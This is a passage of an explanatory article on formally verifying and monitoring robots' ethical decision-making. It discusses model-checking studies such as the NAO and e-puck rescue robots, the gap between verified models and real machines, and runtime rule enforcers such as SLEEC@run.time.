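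Many of these cases are impossible. If task 1 keeps the human further from danger than task 2 does, and task 2 keeps them further from danger than task 3 does, then task 1 must also do better than task 3. An unconstrained search can still include cases where task 3 beats task 1, so that no task beats all the others and the robot chooses nothing. When Bremner and colleagues tried to prove that the robot always ends up with a task, the checker quickly found a counterexample of this kind.

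They therefore restricted the search to comparisons that are transitive, meaning that if *x* beats *y* and *y* beats *z*, then *x* beats *z*. The three-task verification then finished, with 1,708,076 states, and took between 64 and 76 hours per property. They could also prove that the robot always ends up with a task, which took about three days. These results rest on the added assumption of transitivity, which somebody has to justify separately. Bremner and colleagues give informal proofs that it holds, and suggest a monitor to detect violations while the robot is running.

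A verifier could restrict the search further. Bremner and colleagues assume that no two tasks have exactly the same distance. In that case, all the tasks that pass a threshold tie with each other, and the rest have a strict order below them. The table compares the number of cases for three laws:

| Tasks | All answers | Transitive answers | Answers real distances can give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
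| 3 | 19,683 | 6,859 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 387,420,489 | 10,503,459 | 68,921 |
| 5 | about 206 trillion | about 76 billion | 8,741,816 |

(AJPF's state counts are higher because it also varies walking distance, waiting time and whether the human is close to danger, and stores intermediate steps.)

The row for five tasks matters in practice because the reasoner compared five options when the robot rescued the human in Bremner and colleagues' experiments: two objects it could walk to and three points where it could intercept the human. Bremner and colleagues nevertheless consider three tasks sufficient, because the robot's planner adds three when the controller's own options put the human in danger.

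A short argument on paper covers any number of tasks. Suppose *y* is better than *x* under the first law. Then *x* is neither better than *y* nor tied with it, so *x* doesn't beat *y*. The reasoner chooses only a task that beats every other, so it can't choose *x*. Similar arguments work for the other two laws. None of these arguments depends on the comparisons being transitive, which matters only for showing that the reasoner chooses something.

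For a rule as regular as this one, a deductive proof therefore takes less work than a search and is more general. The model checker is still useful because it checks the translated program, which could contain a bug that a proof on paper would not reveal. A reasoner whose rules have many special cases may not have a short proof, and exhaustive search is then more attractive despite the work involved.

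Bremner and colleagues also blame the tool. AJPF was built to check the code that actually runs, which takes more computing than checking an abstract model. Here it checked a translation, so the researchers used the extra computing without verifying the code that runs.

Reasoning about sequences of actions would make the explosion worse. A robot with four possible actions at each step has 4¹⁰, or over a million, ten-step plans, before counting the ways each could go wrong.

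### What the checker takes as given

Like proofs about a governor or an arbiter, these proofs don't cover the accuracy of the labels and predictions the reasoner receives. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) claim only that the aircraft chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs".

The list of options is another input to the reasoner. For each scenario, the researchers hand-wrote a stand-in for the aircraft's planner. If a real planner left an empty field off the list, the agent could land on a road and still satisfy every property.

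In the NAO study, the checker also took the comparisons themselves as given. The robot's Python code works out which task keeps the human further from danger, but the checker just tried every possible answer. This can hide mistakes like the one in the paper's formal definition of ≺, which is back to front and counts the task that leaves the human closer to danger as better. The experiments suggest that the robot's code has the order right, but if it had the same mistake, the reasoner would still pass the verification and would steer people towards danger.

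The proof also does not cover the thresholds, because none of the three properties specifies what distance from danger is acceptable. In most of the experiments, a task was good enough for the human if it kept them at least 1.5 metres from danger. Bremner and colleagues reduced this to 1 metre for an experiment that also used the rule about waiting time, and the robot intercepted the human much closer to the danger.

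The NAO proof also covers the reasoner only up to the point where it chooses a task and records it as current. Another part of the controller then has to carry out the task, and a verifier would need separate evidence that it does so in time.

### Changing contexts

What counts as harm depends on the situation. An aircraft that moves ten metres to the left while on the ground could injure someone, but the same move in the air is probably harmless. In their 2013 aircraft study, Dennis and colleagues handle this by attaching each concern to a flight phase, such as lining up for take-off, and ranking it for that phase.

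This works if the designers know all the contexts and the aircraft is in only one at a time. If contexts overlap, their rankings may not combine into a single ranking. Suppose concern B ranks above concern A in one context, and C ranks above A in another. The agent then cannot compare a plan that violates B with a plan that violates C. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this and leave overlapping and unknown contexts to future work.

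*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen, Lindner and Fisher, 2021) introduced the Juno reasoner. Dennis and Fisher describe Juno as a new version of an earlier system, HERA, built so that AJPF can check it. Designers can use Juno with several ethical theories, including the double-effect principle behind the smart home that wouldn't evacuate. In Dennis's version of that example, people being able to see is worth 0 or 2, depending on the context.

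A proof for one set of values doesn't necessarily hold for another, so a verifier has to search the contexts as well. This is manageable for a few contexts, since five contexts mean five times as many cases. But if the context consists of ten independent yes-or-no facts, such as whether a visitor is present, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible contexts.

Only some properties need to hold in every context. The ranking of convenience and privacy can reasonably vary, but the house must always permit evacuation in a fire. The verifier then needs to check only essential properties like this one across all contexts.

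A machine could also change its values in use, for instance by learning what its users care about. Dennis and Fisher suggest that such a machine could recheck itself against standard scenarios and report any preference that conflicts with them. Nallur doubts that model checkers can handle changing contexts in real time. The NAO results support both positions, because a check that takes under a minute could run whenever the values change, but one that takes three days could not.

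### Rule bases and complete designs

*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, a more recent paper, turns a reasoner's rules into a Petri net, a graph with circles for statements and bars for the rules that connect them. Markers called tokens show which statements hold, and in the fuzzy version each token has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. A verifier works out which arrangements of tokens the net can reach and uses them to find missing rules, contradictions, circular reasoning and redundancy.

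Suppose a care robot has the rule "if the risk is high and a nurse is available, call the nurse", but no sensor or other rule ever establishes that a nurse is available. The robot will never make the call, and a search of the net would reveal the unusable rule. This check is valuable and doesn't require anyone to write an ethical property first, but it doesn't show that the robot makes good choices. If the designers set the scale so that only near-certain death counts as high risk, the net would still have no structural fault.

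Getir Yaman and colleagues' work on SLEEC rules covers more of the machine, because they verify an agent's design as well as checking the rules against each other. The principle is that every timed run of the design must be one that the rule allows:

runs(design) ⊆ runs(rule).

Model checking the whole design can expose faults that a proof about the reasoner alone would miss. Suppose a rule requires a robot to call a nurse within a minute of a fall. The robot's reasoner correctly chooses to call, but the design first allows 40 seconds for the person to answer a question and then 30 seconds to connect. The check would find a run in which the call takes 70 seconds.

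The result still depends on the rule being right, and the dressing robot's rule was wrong. A design can also pass because nothing ever triggers the rule. If the fall detector in the design never reports a fall, the robot never has to call anyone, so every run satisfies the rule. The verifier should also check that at least one run of the design contains a fall report followed by a call.

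## Comparing the verified model with the real machine

The five-by-five grid mentioned earlier is one formal model that can be compared directly with real robots. Both use the consequence engine's rescue scenario, but the model's rescue figures were very different from those in the experiments.

### The same rescue on robots and in a grid

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) used small wheeled robots called e-pucks in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. One e-puck was the rescuer and the others played humans. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software, and the "humans" couldn't sense it. Every half second, the rescuer simulated about 30 possible moves, each ten seconds ahead. If it predicted that a human would reach the hole, it drove into the human's path so that the human's obstacle avoidance would turn it away.

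The rescuer always succeeded with one human. With two humans at equal distances from the hole, it saved both in 3 of 33 runs (9%), one in 16 and neither in 14, so it saved at least one in about 58% of runs.

Dennis and colleagues put the hole in the middle of their grid and started the robot and both humans along one side. In each time step, the robot can move to any square and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. Using PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, they found that human 1 never falls and human 2 falls with probability 0.71875, so both survive in about 28% of cases.

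| Result | E-puck trials | Grid model |
|---|---|---|
| Both humans saved | 9% | 28% |
| Exactly one saved | 48% | 72% |
| Neither saved | 42% | 0% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. If the e-puck's real chance of saving both humans were 28%, it would do so in three or fewer of 33 runs less than 1% of the time. The e-puck also saved nobody in 14 runs, although the grid robot always saves someone. The precision of 0.71875 is no reason to trust it, because the number is exactly 23/32 and comes from fair coin flips in the model, not from a measurement.

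Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how the grid robot moves. It can cross the whole grid in one step, so it is never late if its path is clear. The e-puck covered at most 1 metre in ten seconds while the humans covered 0.7 metres, so it had little time to reach a second human after the first.

The humans also behave differently. At any step where neither human in the grid has moved yet, exactly one is twice as likely to set off as both together. The e-puck humans drove steadily towards the hole from almost the same moment, so the rescuer usually faced two emergencies at once. In some runs it tried to save both and saved neither, which Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, calls "really great dithering". It succeeded in other runs because noise kept the humans from starting at exactly the same time or place, so the rescuer sometimes detected one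 danger first and went to that human.

Human 2 does so badly in the grid because of the robot's first move. Before either human is in danger, the robot always goes to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal. If both humans then step towards the hole, it lies between the robot and human 2.

This is also why Dennis and colleagues couldn't prove that no human ever falls. The robot moves in straight lines, and in several situations it would have had to cross the hole to reach the human. They proved a weaker property instead: if a human is in danger and the robot has a safe path to them, that human does not fall. (The brackets in the printed formula restrict it to runs where the human is in danger at every moment. The grid has no such runs, because both humans start out safe, but the explanation in words makes the intended meaning clear.)

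The weaker property held for both humans, which was surprising because the robot should have to abandon one of them when both are in danger at once. It held because the hole already blocked the path to human 2 in every such case, so the property required nothing of the robot. Dennis and colleagues call this an artefact and note that the result would have differed if the robot had chosen at random among equally good squares. Someone who saw only the successful proof might have concluded that the robot never has to choose between two people.

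Part of the difference may come from the engine rather than the surroundings. The e-pucks ran the original engine with its single score, while the grid robot ran the rewritten one with its strict ranking. Dennis and colleagues don't separate the two effects.

The laboratory experiment also simplifies the real problem. Winfield (2025) points out that there was no real hole, only a danger zone, and that a "collision" was just obstacle avoidance. A person might stop, shout or push past the robot. The 58% result is a good test of the grid, but it isn't an estimate of how often such a robot would save people.

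### Where the mismatches come from

*Simplified space and time* usually shows up in testing when the log records the right choice but the robot arrives too late. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) models BERT 2, the robot that hands over table legs, with a fixed duration for each action. Its hand takes ten seconds to reach the leg and five to grasp it. One requirement is that the robot always reaches a decision within a time limit. With fixed durations, whether it meets that limit depends largely on their sum, so a proof would no longer apply if a worn motor needed 12 seconds to reach the leg. Testers should therefore record the slowest time for each action as well as the average.

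*Assumed human behaviour* tends to cause failures mainly for certain people, such as newcomers. Webster and colleagues deliberately modelled a typical user who knows the robot, always looks at the leg and never loses interest. Their model includes a probability that the person disengages, but they set it to zero. Anyone who changes this value has to be careful, because it applies to every tenth of a second. At 5%, 64% of people would give up within two seconds.

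A wrong assumption about people matters less if the machine can quickly correct for it. The e-puck assumed that each human would keep moving in a straight line at the same speed, which wasn't quite true. But it used fresh positions to make a new prediction every half second, so the error shrank as it got closer.

*Wrong annotations* are hard to find in a log, because every decision looks correct given the labels. Testers need an independent record of what happened, such as video. Farrell and colleagues describe a vehicle that classifies a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus as a pedestrian crossing the road. They also point out that mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign may be far less serious than mistaking it for a 30 mph sign. A verifier can therefore learn little about the danger from a single accuracy figure.

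Small labelling errors can also build up. Webster and colleagues had no measurements of BERT 2's gaze, position and pressure sensors, so they assumed that each is right 95% of the time. If a person is looking at the leg and holding it but isn't yet pulling, a single set of readings wrongly satisfies all three conditions for release with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 4.5%. The robot in the model keeps checking until the conditions hold or time runs out. After ten independent sets of readings, the chance that it has let go too early is about 37%. With sensors that are right 99% of the time, it would be about 9%. Real errors may also persist from one reading to the next, for instance if something blocks the sensor's view, so testers need to measure how often that happens.

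*One-step prediction* can produce runs in which each choice is correct by the reasoner's criteria but the result is bad. For example, the grid robot moved to the far corner when no human was in danger, so the engine did not reject the move. Dithering is similar, since turning towards the other human can be reasonable at each half-second but disastrous when repeated. Tests of single choices miss both problems, so testers have to watch complete runs and work backwards from each failure to the last moment when the robot could still have prevented it.

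Some of these problems have no purely technical fix. Winfield and colleagues could have stopped the dithering with a rule for choosing which human to save, but they deliberately left it out because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis rather than an engineering one.

Code outside the proof causes crashes, frozen sensor readings and late commands, so the robot may do something its reasoner never chose. The e-puck's reasoner ran on a laptop that took positions from a motion-tracking system and communicated with the robot over WiFi. When people spoke to BERT 2, a human operator relayed their words by pressing a key. A proof about either robot's decisions would not cover faults in the laptop, the tracking system or the WiFi link, or mistakes by the operator.

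### Can anyone prove something about a physical machine?

Long before anyone verified a robot, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argued in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that every program works with a model that leaves out most of the world. A correctness proof compares the program with a specification that uses the same model. Nobody can prove that the model fits the world. One of Smith's examples is an American early-warning radar in Greenland that reported a missile attack in 1960 after detecting the rising moon.

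James Fetzer's *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) argues more broadly that no proof can guarantee how a physical machine will perform, even in principle. People can prove things about a program on paper because it is an abstract object, like a number, but a running program causes physical events, and claims about physical events depend on observation.

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had a different worry in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), that proofs about programs don't earn trust the way mathematical proofs do. Mathematicians trust a theorem because others have read the proof, argued about it, simplified it and used it, but hardly anyone reads proofs about programs because they are long and dull.

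In their grid study, Dennis and colleagues cite the papers by Fetzer and by De Millo and his co-authors, but only as background on approaches to verification. They don't answer those papers' objections.

Fetzer is right that a proof can't absolutely guarantee how a machine will behave, but it can still give a good reason to trust the machine if its assumptions are explicit and someone tests them. Engineers can't prove that a bridge will stand either, but they have good reason to trust it if they calculate the loads and test the steel. Fetzer also treats all assumptions about the physical world alike, although a processor almost always executes its instructions correctly and people often fail to walk in a straight line. Smith's version of the argument is more useful for robots because it directs attention to assumptions that often fail, such as those about how people move.

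Model checkers partly resolve the objection from De Millo and his co-authors, because a program now does the checking and nobody has to read a long proof. But people still have to read the formulas, which are usually short, and the swapped comparisons in the NAO study suggest that they don't always do so.

Another reply is to model check the program itself. Dennis and colleagues write that this makes the results "truly apply to the real system". That is fair for the decision program if the machine runs the same program, but the e-pucks ran the original Python engine. AJPF checked a different version, which Dennis and colleagues built, along with the grid, in less than a week.

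Even if the programs had been identical, the proof would still not have covered the sensors, motors and people, and it would still have used a grid in place of the arena. The separate proof of the engine alone needs no model of the surroundings, which makes it much more trustworthy than the grid result, but it can't show whether anyone gets saved. A proof about rescues needs a model of the surroundings, and its reliability depends on how accurate that model is.

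### Bugs in verified software

Verified software outside robotics offers good evidence about code that a proof doesn't cover. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems, which coordinate work across several computers. Each system had a machine-checked proof, but the researchers still found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

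Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the protocols that the developers had verified. Most of the 16 bugs they found were where verified code met unverified code, such as the parts that handle the network and files. Others were in the specifications and the verification tools, so the conditions on the rules and the tools failed, as well as the condition on the model. They then built a testing toolkit that focused on these weak points and could detect 13 of the bugs automatically.

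Xuejun Yang and colleagues had found a similar pattern in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They tested compilers, which translate programs into instructions for the processor, for translation errors. They used about six years of processor time to test CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, and found no such errors in its verified core, although every other compiler they tested had them. CompCert's problems were in parts without a proof and in its description of the processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction.

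A proof can also leave out a step that an attacker can exploit. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2, which then protected most Wi-Fi networks, although other researchers had proved its key exchange secure. The attack tricks a device into installing the same key twice. The proofs were still valid, but they didn't specify when a device should start using the key.

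The verified parts held up very well in these cases, which is encouraging about proofs themselves. The cases also suggest which parts of a robot with a verified ethical reasoner to test: the code that turns detections into labels, the code that lists the options, and the code that carries out the choice. The evidence is indirect, however, because these programs receive digital messages and files, whereas a robot also has to interpret camera images.

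### Testing the fit

Webster and colleagues call their combination of model checking, simulation and physical experiments *corroborative verification and validation*. They check the same requirement by all three methods and investigate any disagreement between the results. Simulation covers more cases than the experiments and includes more physical detail than the formal model.

The formal model for the robot BERT 2 was about 300 lines of PRISM code. The simulator ran the robot's real code with a simulated person, and the experiments used the physical robot. The study began with the formal model and the simulator because experiments are expensive. It mainly compared how often the handover succeeded in the model, the simulator and the experiments. The required success rate was at least 95% for a factory and at least 60% for a research laboratory.

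A rate is a better measure than a yes-or-no result, which can hide a mismatch. "The robot sometimes saves both humans" is true of both the e-pucks and the grid, but their rates, 9% and 28%, are clearly different. However, measuring a rate takes many trials. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of handovers succeed, testers need 59 successes in a row. After 33 in a row, they could only rule out rates below about 91%.

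The methods did disagree about BERT 2. Webster and colleagues revised the models and repeated the checks until all three methods gave matching results. They list three possible causes of a disagreement: an inaccurate model of the system, a badly formulated requirement, and an error in a tool. These correspond to a proof's conditions on the model, the rules and the tool.

When a physical run goes wrong, a team can look for the cause by checking whether the formal model contains that run. If it doesn't, the model has left something out, and the team should correct it and repeat the proof. The e-puck runs in which neither human survived are an example, since human 1 never falls in the grid model. If the model contains the run but the checker reported success, the formula doesn't express the requirement or the tool is faulty. If the checker had already found the run as a counterexample, the model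 was right and the robot needs a new design.

If a simplified model lets people do more than they really would, such as change direction instantly, the property is harder to prove, but a successful proof still applies to real people. If the model lets the robot do more than it really can, the property is easier to prove, but the proof may not apply to the real robot. The grid had this flaw because it let the robot reach any square in one step. A verifier should therefore overestimate what people might do, but not what the machine can do. This works for proofs that something never happens, but a probability such as 28% requires a model that also gets the frequencies right.

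Agreement between the methods isn't conclusive either. A team that keeps adjusting its model until it matches the experiments may fit the quirks of those runs, so it should keep some runs back for a final comparison. The methods can also share a false assumption. Webster and colleagues planned their checks around an attentive, experienced user, so agreement between the checks can't show how the robot would cope with someone who looks away during a handover.

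Testing the parts of a model separately also helps, because if a combined test then fails, there are fewer possible causes to check. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) models a car and a pedestrian separately for a simulated car park, and validates the car model before testing the component that prevents collisions.

### Present practice

Comparisons like these are probably still uncommon. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, reviewed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024, of which 130 used model checking. In 117 papers, the researchers described the system as a set of states with transitions between them. Only 12 used differential equations, the usual mathematics of continuous motion. The five-by-five grid's simplified treatment of space and time is therefore likely to be a common problem.

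Azaiez and colleagues found that 17% of the papers they surveyed combined several formal methods, up from 13% in a 2019 survey. The increase is uncertain because the two surveys searched the literature differently. Azaiez and colleagues counted papers that combined formal methods with each other, not with physical trials, and they don't report how many papers compared a formal model with a real robot.

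In 2026, Farrell and colleagues still describe the "reality gap" between models, simulations and physical systems as a major obstacle. One of their case studies is a robot arm that grasps space debris. Its developers formalised 20 requirements and tested the system in simulation and on a physical testbed. Hardware limits caused problems for some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation. In another case study, developers test whether a firefighting drone's observed behaviour matches what they expect.

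Engineers can also reduce the gap by changing the machine's surroundings instead of the model. Farrell and colleagues note that most working autonomous systems operate only within an *operational design domain*, a stated set of conditions in which people expect them to be reliable. A maintenance robot on a fenced solar farm, for example, rarely meets anyone, so a model with few people in it may be accurate enough. A household robot can't be fenced off from adults, children and pets, so its engineers need a richer model of behaviour and monitors that detect when the assumptions no longer hold.

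## Monitoring and enforcing ethical rules in operation

A household robot will eventually meet a situation that its formal model left out, so engineers also add software that checks the robot while it runs. A *rule monitor* reports when the robot breaks a rule. An *assumption monitor* reports when the world stops matching the model, whether or not the robot has broken a rule. An *enforcer* changes what the robot does.

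Suppose the doctor gives the invented care robot 30 minutes after each missed dose to get the patient to take it or to call the nurse. A rule monitor would report that 30 minutes had passed with no dose and no call. An assumption monitor would report much earlier that the patient hadn't answered a reminder, because the formal model assumes that he always takes, postpones or refuses the dose. An enforcer would call the nurse.

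Only some properties are suitable for monitoring, because a monitor has access to only one run, up to the present. It could never report a violation of the doctor's original rule, which had no deadline, because the robot might still call the nurse later. It also can't determine from a single decision whether a different age would have changed the result, although it could run the reasoner again with another age and compare.

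Farrell and colleagues describe two rule monitors. One detected faults that researchers had deliberately introduced into a robot arm that grasps space debris. The other checked the distance between an overhead robot and a human operator in a simulated warehouse. Reports that a rule has been broken are very useful in testing, but they give a patient little protection because they come after the violation.

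### Detecting a false assumption

In *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) built an assumption monitor for a car's cruise control. The program takes four yes-or-no inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. An environment model that allows every combination has 2⁴ = 16 cases at each step. To reduce the search, Ferrando and colleagues assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, which leaves 10 cases.

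They wanted to prove, roughly, that the car always eventually believes either that it is safe to accelerate or that it is braking. The model checker AJPF needed 4,906 states and about half an hour with every combination allowed, but 1,677 states and just over eight minutes with the two assumptions. *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (2018), a shorter paper by the same researchers, reports smaller counts but a similar reduction.

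Assumptions reduce the work of verification, but a proof that relies on them can succeed even when the property is false in general. Ferrando and colleagues changed a car's program so that the driver could always override it. The driver could then keep accelerating in unsafe conditions, which made the property false, but the proof with the assumptions still succeeded. In a motorway simulator, the researchers could make the car crash by accelerating when it was unsafe.

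To detect such cases, they write the assumptions once, as a *trace expression*, which describes the sequences of events that may occur. From this they generate both the environment model for the proof and the monitor for the running car. The monitor updates its state after every event. This invented run shows how it would apply the second assumption:

| Event | Allowed? | What may not happen next |
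|---|---|---|
| The road becomes safe | yes | nothing ruled out |
| The driver presses the accelerator | yes | the road becomes unsafe |
| The driver releases the accelerator | yes | nothing ruled out |
| The road becomes unsafe | yes | the driver presses the accelerator |
| The driver presses the accelerator | no | (the monitor logs a violation) |

The second row shows how strong the assumption is. If a car ahead brakes suddenly while the driver is accelerating, the road becomes unsafe before any driver could release the accelerator, and the monitor logs a violation. This would happen often in real traffic.

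During testing, developers can respond to a violation by revising the assumption and repeating the proof. For violations in operation, Ferrando and colleagues suggest handing control to a person or a failsafe system, or working out whether the present situation is safe. They point out that a violation may be harmless, since pressing both pedals doesn't necessarily cause a crash. Knowing which assumption failed helps, and the monitor in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) identifies it. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) reports that, with a monitor of this kind, a simulated service robot stayed safe in more environments than its design-time assumptions covered.

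The monitor must also match the proof. Ferrando and colleagues generate their environment model from a formula that, as printed, requires exactly one of two incompatible events, so the driver would always have a foot on one pedal. The monitor would accept a driver who touches neither, a case the proof would not have covered. This may only be a slip in the paper, but they leave for future work a proof that the generated model matches the trace expression.

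### Monitoring physical quantities

Assumptions about motion and time need numerical checks. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, use a theorem prover to generate these checks and to prove that the original safety result covers any run that passes them. In their example, a water tank that holds at most *m* must not overflow. A controller measures the level *x* at least once every ε seconds and chooses a flow *f*, which is negative when the tank is draining.

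Suppose *m* is 10 litres, ε is 2 seconds and the tank now holds 9 litres:

| Monitor | Main check | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | −1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/ε | It rejects an inflow of 0.8 litres per second, which could bring the tank to 10.6 litres. |
| Model monitor | new level = old level + *f* × elapsed time, and elapsed time ≤ ε | With an inflow of 0.5, it reports a fault if the tank holds 10.3 litres after 2 seconds. |
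| Prediction monitor | The level stays within *m* until the next decision, even with the largest expected disturbance. | If the real inflow can exceed the chosen one by 0.1, it rejects 0.5 and accepts 0.4. |

A simpler monitor would check only that the level is below 10 litres, but by the time that check fails, the tank has overflowed. The model monitor also reacts too late in this example, so Mitsch and Platzer add the prediction monitor. If a check fails, the system switches to a fail-safe action that the verifier has already proved safe.

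This guarantee requires a limit on how far reality can depart from the model. Engineers can plausibly give one for a valve, or for the time a robot's hand takes to reach a table leg. It is much harder to give one for a person, who may stop, turn round or fall.

### SLEEC@run.time

Ethical rules need an enforcer that can handle exceptions. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, present one called SLEEC@run.time. Their example is a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre that helps patients with diabetes to exercise and follow a diet. A smartwatch sends it each patient's heart rate, activity and glucose trend, and its camera counts exercise repetitions. It has nine rules:

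| Rule | Situation | Default | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | The patient is ready to train. | Greet them and start. | Close the door for privacy. If the room is too warm, ask to keep it open. |
| S1a | The patient agrees to an open door. | Greet them and start. | none |
| S1b | The room is too warm and the patient refuses an open door. | Close the door and alert the nurse. | none |
| S2 | The patient isn't exercising during training. | Show the next exercise after a minute. | three, described below |
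| S2a | The patient complains of tiredness while exercising. | Encourage them. | Stay silent if they prefer it. |
| S3 | Someone asks for the patient's data. | Share it. | Refuse and explain if the patient hasn't consented or the person has no authority. |
| S4 | The patient asks for food outside mealtimes. | Explain why they can't eat now. | If their glucose is low, give an approved snack and inform the nurse. |
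| S5 | The patient isn't ready at mealtime. | Remind them to eat. | Wake a sleeper gently, but not from REM sleep. Alert the nurse if there is a risk of hypoglycaemia. |
| S6 | The patient is ready for a meal. | Deliver it. | Explain the diet if they want something else. Allow an approved alternative in some cases. |

The enforcer is separate from the robot's own controller and works in a loop called MAPE-K (monitor, analyse, plan and execute, using shared knowledge).

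1. *Monitor.* It turns sensor data into the conditions that the rules mention. A temperature of 26 °C, for example, becomes "too warm".
2. *Analyse.* It runs the rules on these conditions to see which ones apply.
3. *Plan.* It lists the resulting obligations, such as "alert the nurse".
4. *Execute.* It translates the obligations into tasks and sends them to the robot, which carries them out in place of whatever it had planned.

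The knowledge includes an *abstract state machine*, a program of rules of the form "if this condition holds, make these updates". The enforcer executes the same rule model that the developers check, so no programmer has to translate the rules again. De Sanctis and colleagues checked the model by random simulation, by testing conditions that must always hold (such as never ordering the door to be both open and closed), and by an automatic review for typical mistakes. These checks are useful but weaker than an exhaustive proof.

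Rule S2 has three "unless" clauses. Suppose a patient stops after six of ten repetitions, has already had encouragement and reports knee pain. The enforcer evaluates the rule as follows:

1. It is training time and the patient isn't exercising, so the rule applies. The default is to show the next exercise after a minute.
2. The patient did too few repetitions, so the response becomes encouragement.
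3. The patient has already had encouragement, so the response becomes a question on the robot's screen about how to continue.
4. The patient has a physical problem, so the robot says that the session is suspended and alerts the nurse.

Changing one fact at a time gives different results:

| Change | Robot's response |
|---|---|
| The patient has no pain. | It asks how they want to continue. |
| The patient hasn't had encouragement yet. | It encourages them, despite the pain. |
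| The patient did all ten repetitions. | It shows the next exercise after a minute, despite the pain. |

De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot doesn't interrupt a session when the patient only lacks motivation. They say that the robot's ordinary program should deal with severe physical problems. That is a reasonable defence of the second row, but a poor reason to give a new exercise to someone who finished the last one in pain. According to the paper's prose, the last true exception takes priority, which would alert the nurse in both painful cases, but the printed program requires every earlier exception to be true as well. The rule for a fallen person had the same ambiguity about grouping.

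In rule S5, the program's grouping means an awake patient at risk of hypoglycaemia gets only a reminder to eat. Rule S1 has a more obvious fault. If a patient wants privacy and the room is too warm, the robot should ask to keep the door open, but the last exception makes it do nothing if it hasn't asked. The robot therefore asks only if it has already asked, and the session never starts. De Sanctis and colleagues probably meant the opposite condition.

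### Expert feedback and trials

De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four academics in turn about the rules, revising them along the way. The experts generally found the rules correct and effective. One prompted rule S2a, and another suggested splitting the rule about the door. The experts disagreed about rule S3. Two thought that withholding data without consent protects the patient's autonomy, while a third saw it as a legal requirement, which is the view the researchers adopted.

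All four experts work in computing and have published on SLEEC rules, so they were well placed to comment on the form of the rules, but a nurse might have been quicker to ask about the patient in pain.

In the simulated trial, a small wheeled robot ran software that imitated the care robot's sensors and actions. The researchers generated 750 cases with random conditions, and the enforcer produced the expected obligations in all of them. This is good evidence that the enforcer follows the rules, but the expected answers came from the same rules and the same way of reading exceptions, so the trial couldn't reveal a wrong rule. It also didn't test whether a camera can recognise that someone has stopped exercising.

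The physical trial used only rule S2 and ran on ARI, a humanoid robot made by PAL Robotics. ARI displayed an exercise and, in the right conditions, asked the user how to continue. De Sanctis and colleagues present the trial as a demonstration of feasibility.

The enforcer added an average delay of 76.1 milliseconds, and at most 104, between a change in conditions and the robot's receipt of an obligation. Running the rule model took 1.68 milliseconds of that average. The model's running time grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses, counting each default and each exception as one clause. It stayed below about 300 milliseconds for up to roughly 300 clauses, and the robot's nine rules contain about 23.

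De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may miss ethically relevant situations, and that one controlled set-up may not represent others. The ARI prototype doesn't implement time limits yet, so it can't enforce rules that specify "after one minute" or "within five minutes".

### What enforcement adds to a proof

An enforcer can constrain a controller that nobody has verified. For example, ModelPlex's controller monitor accepts any flow in the permitted range, regardless of which program chose it. Verification can then focus on the enforcer and on showing that no command bypasses it. An assumption monitor provides evidence about whether a design-time proof applies to the current run, which no such proof can provide.

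But an enforcer applies the rules written at the design stage, including any mistakes in them. SLEEC@run.time would enforce the faulty version of rule S1. Similarly, a proof that a fail-safe action is safe holds in practice only if the model used in the proof is accurate. Monitoring one run can't show that the machine will always have an acceptable option, so designers still have to prove that in advance.

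### How enforcement fails

If the smartwatch wrongly reports a normal glucose level, a patient with low blood sugar may ask for food and be told why they can't eat, and the log will record that the robot obeyed rule S4. The error can also arise between the sensor and the monitor. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, note that an input library may change the format of data, so they verify separately that the monitor's alarms correspond to real violations. Glucose is commonly measured in either mg/dL or mmol/L, and a dangerously low 60 mg/dL is about 3.3 mmol/L. A monitor that expects mmol/L and raises an alarm below 4 would treat "60" as very high and raise no alarm.

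*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) offers a partial remedy. It derives the weakest assumption about a perception network's outputs that still guarantees safety, then monitors whether the outputs satisfy it. A second, independent sensor is a simpler precaution that can expose a wrong but plausible reading.

The correction can also come too late. At 1 metre per second, a robot travels about 10 centimetres in 104 milliseconds. If it must never come within 50 centimetres of a person and needs 40 centimetres to brake, the enforcer has to intervene when the robot is still 1 metre away. De Sanctis and colleagues also require the robot to be in a stable state before it switches tasks, and their timing doesn't include that wait. Some actions can't be corrected, so they have to be checked beforehand. For example, once the robot has shared a patient's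 data with the wrong person, no later obligation can undo it.

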